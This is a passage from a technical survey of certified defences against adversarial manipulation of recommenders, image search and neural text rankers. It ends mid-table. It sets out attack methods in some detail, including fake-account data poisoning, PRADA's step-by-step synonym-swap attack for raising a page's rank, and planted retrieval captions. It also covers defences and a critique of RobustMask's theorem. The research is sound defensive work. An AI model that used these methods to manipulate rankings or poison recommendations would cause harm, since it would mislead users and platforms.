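The attacks so far all altered the image given to the model. In a recommender system, the attacker can instead alter the training data, which is called data poisoning. Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, in which each user's recommendations depend partly on what other users have done (*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, 2026). Anyone who can register fake accounts can therefore change what other users see without altering those users' own histories.

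Fake accounts are becoming harder to recognise. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack that adds plausible written reviews to the fake ratings. Many defences try to detect such accounts, but without a proof of robustness. One of those in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate how suspicious each user looks, then gives suspicious users less weight in training.

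Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, built the first recommender with a proof against fake users. The attacker may add up to a stated number of them, knows the algorithm and every genuine rating, and may have each fake user rate any number of items in any way. The genuine users' ratings stay as they are. PORE works with any ordinary recommendation algorithm:

1. Draw a random sample of users and train a model on their ratings alone.
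2. Have the model recommend one or more items to each user in the sample, and none to anyone else.
3. Repeat this many times, 100,000 in the main experiments.
4. For each user, count how many models recommended each item, and return the items with the most votes.

In an example from Jia and colleagues, a fake user joins four genuine ones, and a recommender trained on all five switches the third user's recommendation from item 1 to item 2. PORE instead trains four models on two users each. Of the three models whose training data includes the third user, two recommend item 1 to that user and the one also trained on the fake user recommends item 2, so PORE recommends item 1.

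### How many votes a fake account controls

A model whose sample has no fake users is the same model that the genuine data would have produced, so fake users can change only the votes of the other models.

MovieLens-100k, a benchmark of film ratings, has 943 users, and each of PORE's samples contains 200 users. Of the models whose samples include a given genuine user, 199 in 943 (21%) also include a given fake one. One fake account can therefore change at most 21% of the votes for that user's list, two can change at most 38%, and three at most 51%.

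If each model recommends one item per user, the rest of the argument is the same as CostCert's vote count for patches: the attacker has a limited attack budget and must divide it among the items to promote. Let τ be the share of the user's models without a fake account. PORE guarantees that at least r correct items stay in a list of N if

τq > min over c = 1, …, N − r + 1 of (τQ_c + 1 − τ)/c.

Here q is the vote share, before the attack, of the correct item with the r-th most votes. Q_c is the total share of the c weakest items among the N − r + 1 strongest other items. The "correct" items can be the list that PORE returned before the attack, or films that the user is known to like.

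Suppose a user's list has three films, A, B and C, with 28%, 27% and 26% of the votes. D has 10%, E has 9%, and no model recommends anything else. The table shows the votes that remain in models without fake accounts, as percentages of all the user's votes after the attack.

| Fake accounts | Votes under their control | Clean votes for A, B, C | Clean votes for D, E | Original films sure to stay |
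|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28, 27, 26 | 10, 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 21 | 22, 21, 21 | 8, 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 38 | 17, 17, 16 | 6, 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 51 | 14, 13, 13 | 5, 4 | 0 |

One fake account gives the attacker 21 points. Lifting D above C takes about 13, and pushing out A or B instead takes only a few more, so no single film is guaranteed to stay in the list. Pushing out two of the three would require lifting both D and E to B's level, which takes about 28 points, more than the attacker has. At least two of the three films therefore stay, though not necessarily in their original order.

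These figures assume exact vote shares, but PORE estimates the shares from its 100,000 models. It divides a permitted error probability of 0.001 among all users and films, so the chance that even one user's guarantee is wrong is at most one in a thousand. This requires wider confidence intervals, and with them the guarantee in the example still holds against one fake account but not against two.

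The formula also limits how many fake accounts PORE can withstand. With lists of ten films, samples of 200 users and one vote per model, it can't guarantee a single film on MovieLens-100k against more than 10 fake accounts, even if every model recommends the same film. On MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and samples of 500, the limit is 27. These limits are about 1.1% and 0.4% of genuine users.

### Results on MovieLens

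Jia and colleagues hid a quarter of each user's ratings and counted the hidden films as correct. They tried PORE with two algorithms: item-based recommendation, which looks for films with similar ratings, and Bayesian personalized ranking, which did best in a set of benchmarks published by Microsoft. Without an attack, this share of the ten recommended films was correct:

| Ratings and algorithm | One model trained on everyone | PORE |
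|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100k, Bayesian ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, Bayesian ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

Voting barely reduces accuracy and sometimes improves it. However, this comparison used larger samples than the certification experiments, with 300 and 1,000 users instead of 200 and 500. At 300 users per sample, one fake account on MovieLens-100k would control 32% of a user's votes instead of 21%. Accuracy was, however, similar at different sample sizes in the experiments.

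Certified precision falls as fake users join, at a rate that depends on the sample size and the number of items each model recommends. Larger samples give higher certified precision against a few fake users, but it drops faster as more join. The same happens when each model recommends several items instead of one. The guarantees held against the most fake users when samples were small and each model recommended one item.

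PORE also did much better than a certificate that was adapted from classifiers and treats each item separately. On MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, that certificate guaranteed nothing with even one fake user. PORE still gave a guarantee there, though it used only 1,000 models because each took longer to train.

### Limiting what a fake account can rate

PORE allows a fake user to rate all 1,682 films in MovieLens-100k, but such an account would be easy to spot because a genuine user rates 106 on average. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, therefore limit the number of ratings per fake user. Their method randomly deletes both whole users and individual ratings, so a fake user can disappear from the training data either way. They report stronger overlap guarantees than PORE's on MovieLens-100k.

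The gain depends on how strictly the number of ratings per fake user is limited. If the method deletes each user with probability 0.8, ten fake users all disappear in 11% of the samples. If it also deletes each remaining rating with probability 0.8, and each fake user has only five ratings, this rises to 24%. For fake users with 106 ratings each, deleting individual ratings adds practically nothing, because a fake user who isn't deleted will almost always keep some ratings.

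### Promoting a chosen item

An overlap guarantee is a poor defence against a seller who wants to promote one product. If nine of ten recommendations provably stay the same, that product could still take the tenth place. In the example with three films, a single fake account controls 21.1% of the votes and C keeps 20.5%, so the proof can't rule out that a film no model had recommended replaces C.

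*Spattack* (2025), a paper on poisoning recommenders, describes such targeted attacks as typically stealthier and more harmful than attacks that degrade the whole list. PORE's certificate covers attacks on the list as a whole. Preventing a promotion would require a guarantee that the promoted item stays out of the list, and Jia and colleagues leave open how to bound the number of genuine users who would see it.

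## Image search: certifying the nearest match

Most of the certificates for labels and recommendations are based on counting votes, but image search usually doesn't involve votes. It turns images into points in space and ranks them by distance, so a certificate has to bound how far an attacker can move a point.

### Embeddings, galleries and Recall@k

A neural network called the encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers that serve as the image's coordinates. Training moves the embeddings of photos of the same thing close together and those of different things apart. The system computes the embeddings of all gallery images in advance. When a user submits a photo, the system embeds it and returns the gallery images with the nearest embeddings.

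Image search is usually scored by Recall@k. A query scores 1 if at least one of the k nearest gallery images has the same class as the query, such as a bird species or a single product, and 0 otherwise. The score for a test set is the average over its queries. Recall@5 gives a query with one right result the same score as a query with five.

An attacker can alter either the query or a stored image. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) does both, to raise or lower the rank of a chosen image. *QAIR* (2021) attacks the query without access to the encoder's weights. On a benchmark of bird photographs, it succeeded against defended models, including robustly trained ones, much more often than earlier attacks did.

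### Averaging embeddings

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) gave the first certificate for the nearest match in image search. The certificate covers an attacker who makes a change of bounded l2 norm to the query.

Ordinary randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the labels assigned to noisy copies of an input. This doesn't work for an encoder that outputs 128 real numbers, because practically no two noisy copies get the same output. RetrievalGuard instead averages the embeddings of the noisy copies, for the query and for every gallery image, then searches as usual among the averages.

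The proof starts from a margin d, which is the distance from the query to the nearest gallery image of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest image of the right class. If d is positive, the first result has the right class.

Suppose a customer's photo of a shoe lies 0.6 from the nearest photo of the same shoe and 1.1 from the nearest photo of anything else, so the gap d is 0.5. If an attack moves the query's embedding by 0.2, the right shoe is at most 0.8 away and every wrong product is at least 0.9 away. In general, the right product stays nearest if the shift is smaller than d/2, because its distance grows by less than d/2 and the distance to any wrong product shrinks by less than d/2.

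### How far the average can move

The attacker changes pixels, so the proof also needs a limit on how far a change of l2 size ‖δ‖ can move the averaged embedding:

1. The noisy copies of the original query form one Gaussian cloud, and those of the altered query form another. Where the clouds overlap, they contribute the same embeddings to both averages.
2. The share of each cloud outside the overlap is Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − Φ(−‖δ‖/2σ).
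3. Let F be the length of the longest embedding the encoder can produce. At worst, the share that disappears had embeddings of length F in one direction, and the share that replaces it has embeddings of length F in the opposite direction.
4. The average therefore moves by at most 2F times that share.

An encoder that outputs one vector on one side of a flat boundary and the opposite vector on the other reaches this limit, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the encoder. Setting it equal to d/2 and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

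r = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F)).

Most encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so F = 1. With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the radius is 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.5625), or about 0.03.

The formula also limits the radius to 2σΦ⁻¹(0.75), about 1.35σ, which it reaches when d = 2F. All embeddings lie within F of the origin, so no two can be more than 2F apart, and d cannot exceed 2F. A smoothed classifier with 100,000 noisy copies can reach a radius of 3.8σ.

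| σ | Radius for a margin of 0.5 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.35 |

The d/2 rule certifies a smaller radius than necessary because it assumes that one shift can move the query directly away from the right image and directly towards the wrong one, which is possible only if all three points lie on a line. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) use the exact geometry in a related problem, where a model recognises a class by comparing an image with the average embedding of a few examples. They measure the distance from the image's embedding to the boundary where two class averages are equally near. If a and b are the embedding's distances to the wrong and right class averages, and D is the distance between those averages, the boundary is (a²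 − b²)/(2D) away.

In the shoe example, if the right and wrong photos are 1.2 apart, the boundary between them is 0.35 away, compared with d/2 = 0.25. Using this distance instead of d/2 in Wu and colleagues' bound would raise the radius from 0.031 to 0.045. A gallery search would have to check the boundary with every wrong image, because the nearest wrong image may not have the nearest boundary.

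### The cost of sampling

RetrievalGuard estimates the averages from n noisy copies and subtracts a correction from the margin:

4√(8F² ln(4(m + 1)/α)/(3n)),

where m is the number of dimensions and α the permitted error. With 128 dimensions and α = 0.01, the correction is 0.07 for 100,000 copies, 0.22 for 10,000 and 0.68 for 1,000. A query with an estimated margin of 0.5 would get no certificate at all from 1,000 copies.

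The number of dimensions hardly matters because it appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 128 to 512 dimensions raises the correction by about 6%.

The correction should be slightly larger, because the proof treats the nearest right-class image as fixed in advance, but that image is chosen using the sample. If the gallery had ten images of the right class, dividing the permitted error among them would raise the correction from 0.068 to about 0.071.

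Computation is a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues needed about three minutes on one GPU to process 100,000 copies of each image. At that speed, preparing a gallery of 10,000 images would take three weeks. This would only have to be done once, but each new query would take three more minutes.

### Results on products, birds and cars

Wu and colleagues tested RetrievalGuard on three benchmarks, always with test classes that the encoder had not seen in training:

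- Online-Products has 120,053 product photos. The encoder trained on 11,318 products, and the test used another 1,000.
- CUB200 has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, half of them for training.
- CARS196 has 16,185 photos of 196 car models, also split in half.

The encoder was a ResNet-50 with 128 dimensions. The measure was certified Recall@1, the share of queries whose first result has the right class and whose certified radius exceeds a given size. The paper plots it as curves and gives no table of values.

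The curves show that, as in classification, more noise makes larger radii possible but lowers certified Recall@1 at small radii. On Online-Products, training the encoder on noisy images gave better results than ordinary training at every noise level.

Wu and colleagues varied the other settings on Online-Products with σ = 1. With 10,000 copies, the sampling correction eliminated the margin for 14% of the queries that had been matched correctly using the estimated averages. With 100,000 copies, this fell to about 4%, and using a million improved certified Recall@1 only slightly. Changing the permitted error made little difference.

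Embeddings with more dimensions gave higher certified Recall@1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the encoder separating dissimilar images by wider margins in a larger space, which would easily outweigh the slightly larger sampling correction.

### What stays fixed and what can change

The certificate guarantees only the class of the first result, so an attack may still replace one photo of the shoe with another. That hardly matters for a shopping app, but someone trying to find the source of a particular photograph may need that exact image. The certificate doesn't cover later results, and it exists only for queries whose first result was right before the attack.

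The guarantee also assumes a clean gallery. RetrievalGuard's bound would cover one kind of tampering, although the paper does not claim this. The gallery embeddings are averages too, so a small change to a stored image can move its embedding only by the same limited amount. If the attacker alters one stored image but not the query, only one of the two distances changes, so the embedding can move by up to d instead of d/2 without changing the nearest match. In the shoe example, this would give an exclusion guarantee for first place with a radius of about 0.06.

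But no such bound applies to an attacker who adds new items. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested such an attack on a system that finds captions for images, with a pool of 25,000 captions. A planted caption with only two malicious tokens (words or parts of words) reached the top five for 40% of the queries. With five tokens, it always came first. The section on retrieval for language models describes the different approach needed to certify poisoned collections.

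### From one neighbour to k

Wu and colleagues leave k nearest neighbours to future work. Adapting the geometry to Recall@k only requires replacing the nearest wrong-class image in the margin with the k-th nearest. If the embedding shifts by less than half of this new margin, at most k − 1 wrong images can be closer than the right one, so the right one stays in the top k.

Suppose the right shoe is 0.6 from the query, and the wrong products are at 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1. The first result is wrong, so RetrievalGuard certifies nothing. But the margin for the top two is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and for the top three it is 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the certified radii would be about 0.02 and 0.03 before the sampling correction. That correction would have to cover more images, but the overhead is again only logarithmic.

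Like the top-k theorem for labels, a sharper version would use the fact that k wrong images have to overtake the right one at once. If two wrong images lie in opposite directions from the query, moving the query towards one moves it away from the other. For a given group of k wrong images, finding the smallest shift that puts them all ahead of the right one is a quadratic program, like the one in QuadAttacK. The difficulty is that a large gallery has many possible groups.

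Keeping the same k images would be much harder, because in a dense gallery the results at positions k and k + 1 are often almost equally far from the query.

### Searching for captions

Feature-Space Smoothing, the 2026 method for matching images with captions, also averages embeddings but does not have the 1.35σ ceiling. RetrievalGuard's bound uses only the maximum length of an embedding. Xia and colleagues also measure how much the noise changes the embedding of the particular image. Let S be (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between the noisy embeddings and the clean one. Let γ be the similarity to the clean embedding below which some other caption could take first place. The radius is then

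σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

An encoder whose output barely changes under noise has S close to 1 and can get a large radius. But if two captions match the image almost equally well, γ is also close to 1, which cancels most of the gain.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on MS-COCO's 5,000 test images. The table shows their results with σ = 0.25 and SigLIP 2, the better of the two encoders they tried. Without smoothing, the first caption was correct for 67.7% of images, and the top five included a correct one for 77.9%.

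| l2 radius | Certified, first caption | Certified, top five captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.1% | 71.3% |
| 0.125 | 27.3% | 29.8% |
| 0.25 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 16.4% |

More than half of the certificates for the first caption are lost at a radius of 0.125. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the many captions that have similar meanings and therefore lie close together.

Allowing five captions instead of one also helps much less than allowing five labels did on ImageNet. One likely reason is that the test compares the right caption with only one rival at a time. The theorem covers only the first caption.

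All of this assumes that the attacker changes the image and the captions stay fixed. Text queries are vulnerable too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that changing one or two characters of a text query made CLIP, a widely used encoder for images and text, worse at finding the right images. The paper trains a more robust text encoder but does not certify its robustness.

### Voting on the result

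A system could take a vote over search results, which it can't do with embeddings, by running a separate search for each noisy copy of the query and counting the class of each first result. This makes the search engine a classifier, so the ordinary smoothing certificate applies. If 99% of the searches put the right class first, the certified radius is 2.33σ, well above RetrievalGuard's maximum.

The searches could also vote for individual images. If the images were ranked by votes, the top-k theorem for labels would guarantee that a particular image stays in the top k. But each query would take 100,000 searches instead of one, and near-identical photos would split the vote. Wu and colleagues did not compare RetrievalGuard with either scheme. In Xia and colleagues' tests on ImageNet classification, averaging and voting did about equally well, with mean certified radii of 1.14 and 1.23 for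 SigLIP 2 and 0.91 and 0.83 for another encoder.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to near-duplicate matching, which platforms use to recognise re-uploaded harmful images. A perceptual hash gives each image a short code, and two images match if their codes are similar enough. Its method, DualShield, adds noise to both the upload and the stored reference 5,000 times and takes a vote on whether they match. A certificate proves that no change to the upload within the radius can stop the match.

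With σ = 0.1, the mean certified radius was about 0.299 for each of eight hashes, more than twice RetrievalGuard's ceiling at that noise level. This is almost the largest radius that 5,000 votes can certify, so in nearly every case the votes must have been unanimous, and more votes would have certified a larger radius. Part of the radius comes from altering each reference image slightly before publication to make it easier to match. Without that step, the mean radius was 0.252.

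Even 0.3 is tiny for these 512 by 512 pixel images. Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. Attacks with full knowledge of the system and an l2 limit of 40 succeeded against DualShield only 0.09% of the time, so either the certificate is very conservative or better attacks remain to be found.

A match certificate is also of little use if the hash matches unrelated images. One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated images in the test, yet its certified radius was as large as the others'. Even when a match between an upload and its reference is certified, another stored image can score higher, so the certificate does not guarantee the reference's rank.

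### Certificates without sampling

Other researchers certify the encoder by calculating limits on its output for every permitted input. Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2023), in *Certified Defense for Content Based Image Retrieval*, argue that classification certificates don't apply to image search because the attacker has different goals. They define a separate kind of certified robustness for search and train encoders to satisfy it more often. Their 2025 journal paper, *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, develops both kinds of defence.

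In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train perceptual hashes so that such limits stay tight. They certify against two attacks: evasion, in which an altered image no longer matches its own reference, and collision, in which an altered image matches an unrelated one. Collisions are a practical problem, as *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports exact collisions in Apple's NeuralHash, and near-collisions in Microsoft's PhotoDNA after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 evaluations.

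When an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, CertPHash rules out evasion for 100% of test images and collisions for 95%. With ordinary adversarial training, the rates were 0.01% and 0%. These rates depend on how similar two hash codes must be to match. C-PDQ, a version of CertPHash, matched every unrelated pair in the DualShield test, which used a single threshold for all eight hashes.

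## Text search: keeping altered documents out of the top results

The image search certificates mostly concern an attacker who alters the query. In text search, the attacker is more often the author of a web page who edits the page to make it rank higher. The guarantee that fits this attacker is exclusion, which means that no document ranked below k can enter the top k, however its author edits it within a stated limit.

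Two methods for neural search offer a guarantee that altered documents stay out of the top results. CertDR (2022) has a valid proof but certifies few queries. RobustMask (2025) reports certifying many more, but the theorem behind its certificates is wrong as printed.

### How a page climbs the ranking

Search engines often rank documents in two stages. First, a fast method picks perhaps 100 or 1,000 candidates from millions of documents. One such method is BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the query. A neural ranker, often a version of Google's language model BERT, then processes the query together with each candidate and gives the pair a relevance score between 0 and 1. The engine sorts the candidates by this score.

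The old way to cheat is to stuff a page with likely search words, which spam filters easily catch. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different group from RetrievalGuard's, showed in *PRADA* that replacing a few words with synonyms works about as well on long pages and is much harder to notice. The attacker can't see the ranker's weights or scores, only the order of the results. The attack has four steps:

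1. Send many queries to the search engine and record the ranked lists. Train a substitute ranker to put the engine's first result above the others.
2. Use the substitute's gradients to find the words that influence the page's rank most.
3. Use the gradients again to compute how the embeddings of those words would have to change for the page to rank higher.
4. Take the words one at a time. Pick the synonym whose embedding is closest to the desired one, put it in the page, and check the page's rank on the real engine. Keep the synonym only if the page has risen.

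In one example, changes such as replacing "today" with "currently" and "useful" with "helpful" raised a page about Japan's system of government from position 60 to 35.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on MS MARCO, a benchmark built from real Bing queries. It has a collection of web documents, which average 1,129 words, and a collection of short passages, which average 58 words. For each of 200 queries per collection, they attacked nine texts ranked between 11 and 100. The last two rows of the table cover only documents.

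| | Synonym swaps (PRADA) | Repeating the query's words |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that rose | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| Words changed per document | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| Passages that rose | 91.4% | 99.5% |
| Words changed per passage | 7.8% | 24.0% |
| Altered documents that people took for unaltered | 85% | 6% |
| Caught by a spam detector at its strictest setting | 19.2% | 99.4% |

The same people judged 88% of the genuine documents to be unaltered, so they could barely tell PRADA's pages from the originals. The success rates count any rise in rank as a success, even by one position, so they don't show how many pages reached the first ten results.

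### CertDR's guarantee

In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed CertDR as a defence against their own attack. For a given query, CertDR certifies that every candidate document ranked below position k stays below it after any permitted edit. An edit may replace any number of words, but each replacement must come from a synonym table that the defender also knows.

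The proof compares the edited documents with the document at position k, whose text stays the same, so it holds even if every author below position k edits at once. Authors inside the top k can also raise their own scores without letting another document in, though this may change the order within the top k.

### Averaging over synonyms

CertDR is a form of randomized smoothing that replaces words with synonyms instead of adding noise. Each word has a perturbation set, which contains its closest synonyms. To score a document, CertDR makes many random versions of it, replacing every word with a random member of its perturbation set, and averages the ranker's scores for these versions. It then sorts the candidates by these averages.

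The certificate needs a limit on how far an author can raise a document's average:

1. Suppose the author replaces w with a synonym w′. CertDR now draws a random word from the perturbation set of w′ instead of the set of w. Let o_w be the share of words that the two sets have in common, for the synonym that makes this share smallest.
2. A random version of the edited document could also have come from the original if every draw is a word that both sets contain. The probability of this is at least the product of the overlaps o_w over all the words.
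3. CertDR assumes that the perturbation sets of synonyms have equal sizes, so the original and the edited document produce each shared version with the same probability. These versions add the same amount to both averages.
4. The rest of the versions make up at most a share o_d = 1 − (product of the overlaps). Each of them scores at most 1, so the average can rise by at most o_d.

RetrievalGuard's proof uses the same idea with two overlapping clouds of noisy images. Wu and colleagues also prove that the limit is tight. A ranker could give a score of 1 to every version that only the edited document can produce, so nobody can lower o_d without knowing more about the ranker.

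The test for a certificate follows directly. Let s_k be the average score of the document at position k. The guarantee holds if

s_k − s_{k+1} > the largest o_d among the documents below position k.

This is more cautious than necessary because it adds the strongest rival's score to the most editable rival's o_d, even when these are different documents. Suppose the third result scores 0.80, the fourth scores 0.30 and can gain at most 0.20, and a long page further down scores 0.02 and can gain at most 0.60. Neither rival can exceed 0.62, so the top three are safe. The test still fails to certify them, because the margin of 0.50 between the third and fourth results is smaller than 0.60. Comparing 0.80 with each document's own maximum possible score would fix this, and CertDR already estimates every candidate's average score to sort them.

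### The cost of length

Every replaceable word multiplies the overlap by another factor below 1, so the required margin grows quickly with the length of the text:

| Replaceable words | 99.9% overlap per word | 99% overlap | 95% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 58 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |
| 1,129 | 0.68 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

For a passage of average length, even with an overlap of 99% per word, the document at position k must outscore the next one by more than 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

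The required margin must also cover sampling error. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 random versions per document and allowed for an error of 0.086, which raises the required margin in this example from 0.44 to about 0.53. With 10,000 versions, the error would shrink to about 0.03.

Margins this large are rare in a ranked list. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps between neighbouring results can't add up to more than 1. If the test requires a margin above 0.5, a list can pass it for at most one value of k.

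Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1, as do synonyms with identical perturbation sets, so neither lowers a document's combined overlap. Any longer documents that pass the test must do so because they contain such words. After the allowance for sampling error, a 1,129-word document can pass only if its average overlap per word is above about 99.8%.

### How many queries CertDR certifies

The table gives the share of 200 queries for which CertDR certified the top k, with BERT and with BM25 as the ranker.

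| k | BERT, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, documents | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For BERT on passages, CertDR certifies the top five twice as often as the top four. Each certificate depends on a single gap, and the gap between the fifth and sixth results is sometimes large when the gap between the fourth and fifth is small. The lower rate for the top four shows only that the proof fails more often there, although Wu and colleagues take it to mean that the fifth document can easily get into the top four.

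Almost no certificates remain beyond the first ten results. Duet, an older neural ranker, had none for k = 10 on either collection.

Smoothing also makes the search results worse. The usual measure is MRR@10, which scores a query 1 if the first relevant document is in first place, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10, or 0 if none is in the top ten. On documents, BERT's average fell from 0.4428 to 0.3635. Most of the random versions read badly, and a ranker that hadn't trained on such text scored even lower, at 0.2259.

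### PRADA against certified lists

Wu and colleagues also ran PRADA against CertDR and compared it with an ordinary defence, which trains the ranker on randomly altered documents. These are measured results, not guarantees:

| | No defence | Training on altered text | CertDR, certified lists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that rose | 96.7% | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Passages that rose | 91.4% | 64.6% | 57.4% |

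More than half of the attacks on certified passages succeeded by this measure. This doesn't contradict the certificates, because a passage that moves from position 60 to 35 counts as a success for the attacker but is still outside the top five.

The comparison favours CertDR because its column excludes every query it failed to certify. For documents, the test used top-ten certificates, which CertDR gave to only six of the 200 queries (3%), so the 40.0% comes from very few lists.

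CertDR's largest practical weakness is its reliance on a synonym table. The guarantee doesn't cover documents altered with misspellings or with synonyms missing from the defender's table.

### Masking words instead of swapping them

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove that assumption. It allows an attacker to replace words with anything. The method hides most of a document's words at random, much like the random ablation of image pixels, and averages the ranker's scores over many such copies. BERT suits this method well because it was trained to fill in masked words.

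Let T be the number of words in the document, m the number that each copy keeps, and R the number that the author changes. As with pixels, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, m) / C(T, m),

where C(n, m) is again the number of ways to choose m things from n. Only this share of the copies can change their scores.

In Liu and colleagues' comparisons with CertDR, RobustMask certified the top ten for 58% of queries, against CertDR's 9.5%, and cut PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. They also report certifying over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30% of the text. The two certification figures, unlike PRADA's success rate, depend on a theorem about how far an edit can raise a document's average score.

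### An extra factor in the theorem

Theorem 1 in *RobustMask* says that the rise is smaller than

β × Δ / C(T, m),

where β is the average relevance score of the masked copies of the altered document. What follows is a new check of this formula, not a published correction.

In a small example, the document is "old shoes", the query is "new boots", and each copy keeps one of the document's two words. The ranker gives a copy a score of 1 if its visible word is in the query and 0 otherwise, so the document's average is 0. If the author changes the text to "new boots", the average becomes 1. Every copy now shows a changed word, so Δ = 1, and every copy scores 1, so β = 1. There are two ways to keep one word out of two, so the theorem limits the rise to 1/2, but the actual rise is 1.

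The error grows with the length of the text. There are about 40 million ways to keep 6 words out of 58. If an author replaces an irrelevant 58-word passage with a perfect answer of the same length, the score can rise by at most about 0.000000025 according to the printed formula.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The step before it adds up the scores of all the copies that show a changed word, each weighted by its probability, 1/C(T, m). There are Δ × C(T, m) such copies, so their probabilities add up to Δ, and the weighted sum of scores is at most βΔ. The last step then multiplies by 1/C(T, m) again, although Δ already includes it.

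(The proof also gives a formula for Δ that is the chance of hiding all the changed words, where it needs the chance of showing at least one. The theorem itself has the right formula.)

### A score the attacker can choose

Without the extra factor, the limit is βΔ. This resembles the bound that Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved for text classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, whose approach RobustMask closely follows, but β has a different meaning there. In classification, a label can lose only the votes it had in the affected copies of the original text, which the defender has. In ranking, a document climbs by gaining score, and the gain depends on the affected copies of the altered text. The defender doesn't have that text, and the attacker will choose its words to make β as large as possible.

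RobustMask estimates β by picking positions at random and averaging the scores of the masked copies that leave at least one of them unmasked. It does not search for the words that would raise the score most. Liu and colleagues checked the estimate on 100 samples and found that β was very close to the document's overall average score when enough words changed. This supports the approximation for random changes, but not for the worst possible change, which a certificate has to cover.

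Zeng and colleagues also estimate their own β from random positions, then replace it with the label's overall share of the votes. *MaskPure* (2024), a later defence for text classifiers, uses the same approximation, which can be too optimistic. Suppose a label has 80% of the votes and 35% of the copies show a changed word. Under the approximation, the label loses at most 0.80 × 0.35 = 28 points and keeps a majority, with 52%. But if all of those copies had voted for the label, it could lose all 35 points and fall to 45%.

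### What the plain bound would certify

There is a simple way to repair the certificate. No score exceeds 1, so β is at most 1 and the rise is at most Δ. The top k are then safe if the document at position k outscores the next one by more than Δ, using the largest Δ of any document below position k. For a passage of 58 words, the required margin is:

| Words changed | 90% masked (6 kept) | 60% masked (23 kept) | 30% masked (41 kept) |
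|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.93 | over 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.89 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

PRADA changed four or five words in an average passage. Even with 90% of the words masked, certifying against five changed words takes a margin of 0.43, about the same as CertDR needs for 58 synonym swaps with 99% overlap. Masking needs far more margin per changed word because the attacker may write anything, while CertDR assumes the attacker must use a known synonym table.

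Changing 30% of the passage means changing 17 words, which requires a margin of 0.89, but the printed formula gives about 0.00000002. With a threshold that low, the test passes almost whenever the document at position k has the higher estimated score. RobustMask's procedure, as printed, also doesn't account for sampling error, and an average over 1,000 copies can easily be off by a few hundredths.

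The claim about 30% of the text is hard to reconcile with the plain bound. A ranked list can have at most one gap above 0.89, so if "over 20% of candidates" means a share of the top ten positions, the plain bound could certify at most one of those ten for passages of average length. Longer texts are harder to certify at the same percentages, because doubling the number of words raises the required margin from 0.89 to 0.99.

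The 58% figure could still hold for small edits, since Liu and colleagues don't say how many changed words it covers. Checking it would require the gap between the tenth and eleventh results for each query. As of January 2026, Liu and colleagues had posted only the original version of their preprint, dated 29 December 2025, with no link to code. A later version may have corrected the theorem. The experiments may also have used a different formula from the printed one, but this can't be checked without the code. Until someone recomputes the certificates, neither certification figure is proved.

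### What masking does in tests

RobustMask's results against actual attacks don't depend on the theorem, and they are fairly good. Liu and colleagues attacked two rankers on TREC DL 2019, a set of queries with detailed relevance judgements by professional assessors. One ranker was BERT and the other was BGE, a widely used embedding model. Each attack changed at most 5% of a text. The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded in the test for the top ten. (The original tables label these numbers "defense success rate", but the discussion treats them as the attacker's success, so lower is better.)

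| Ranker | Query text inserted | PRADA |
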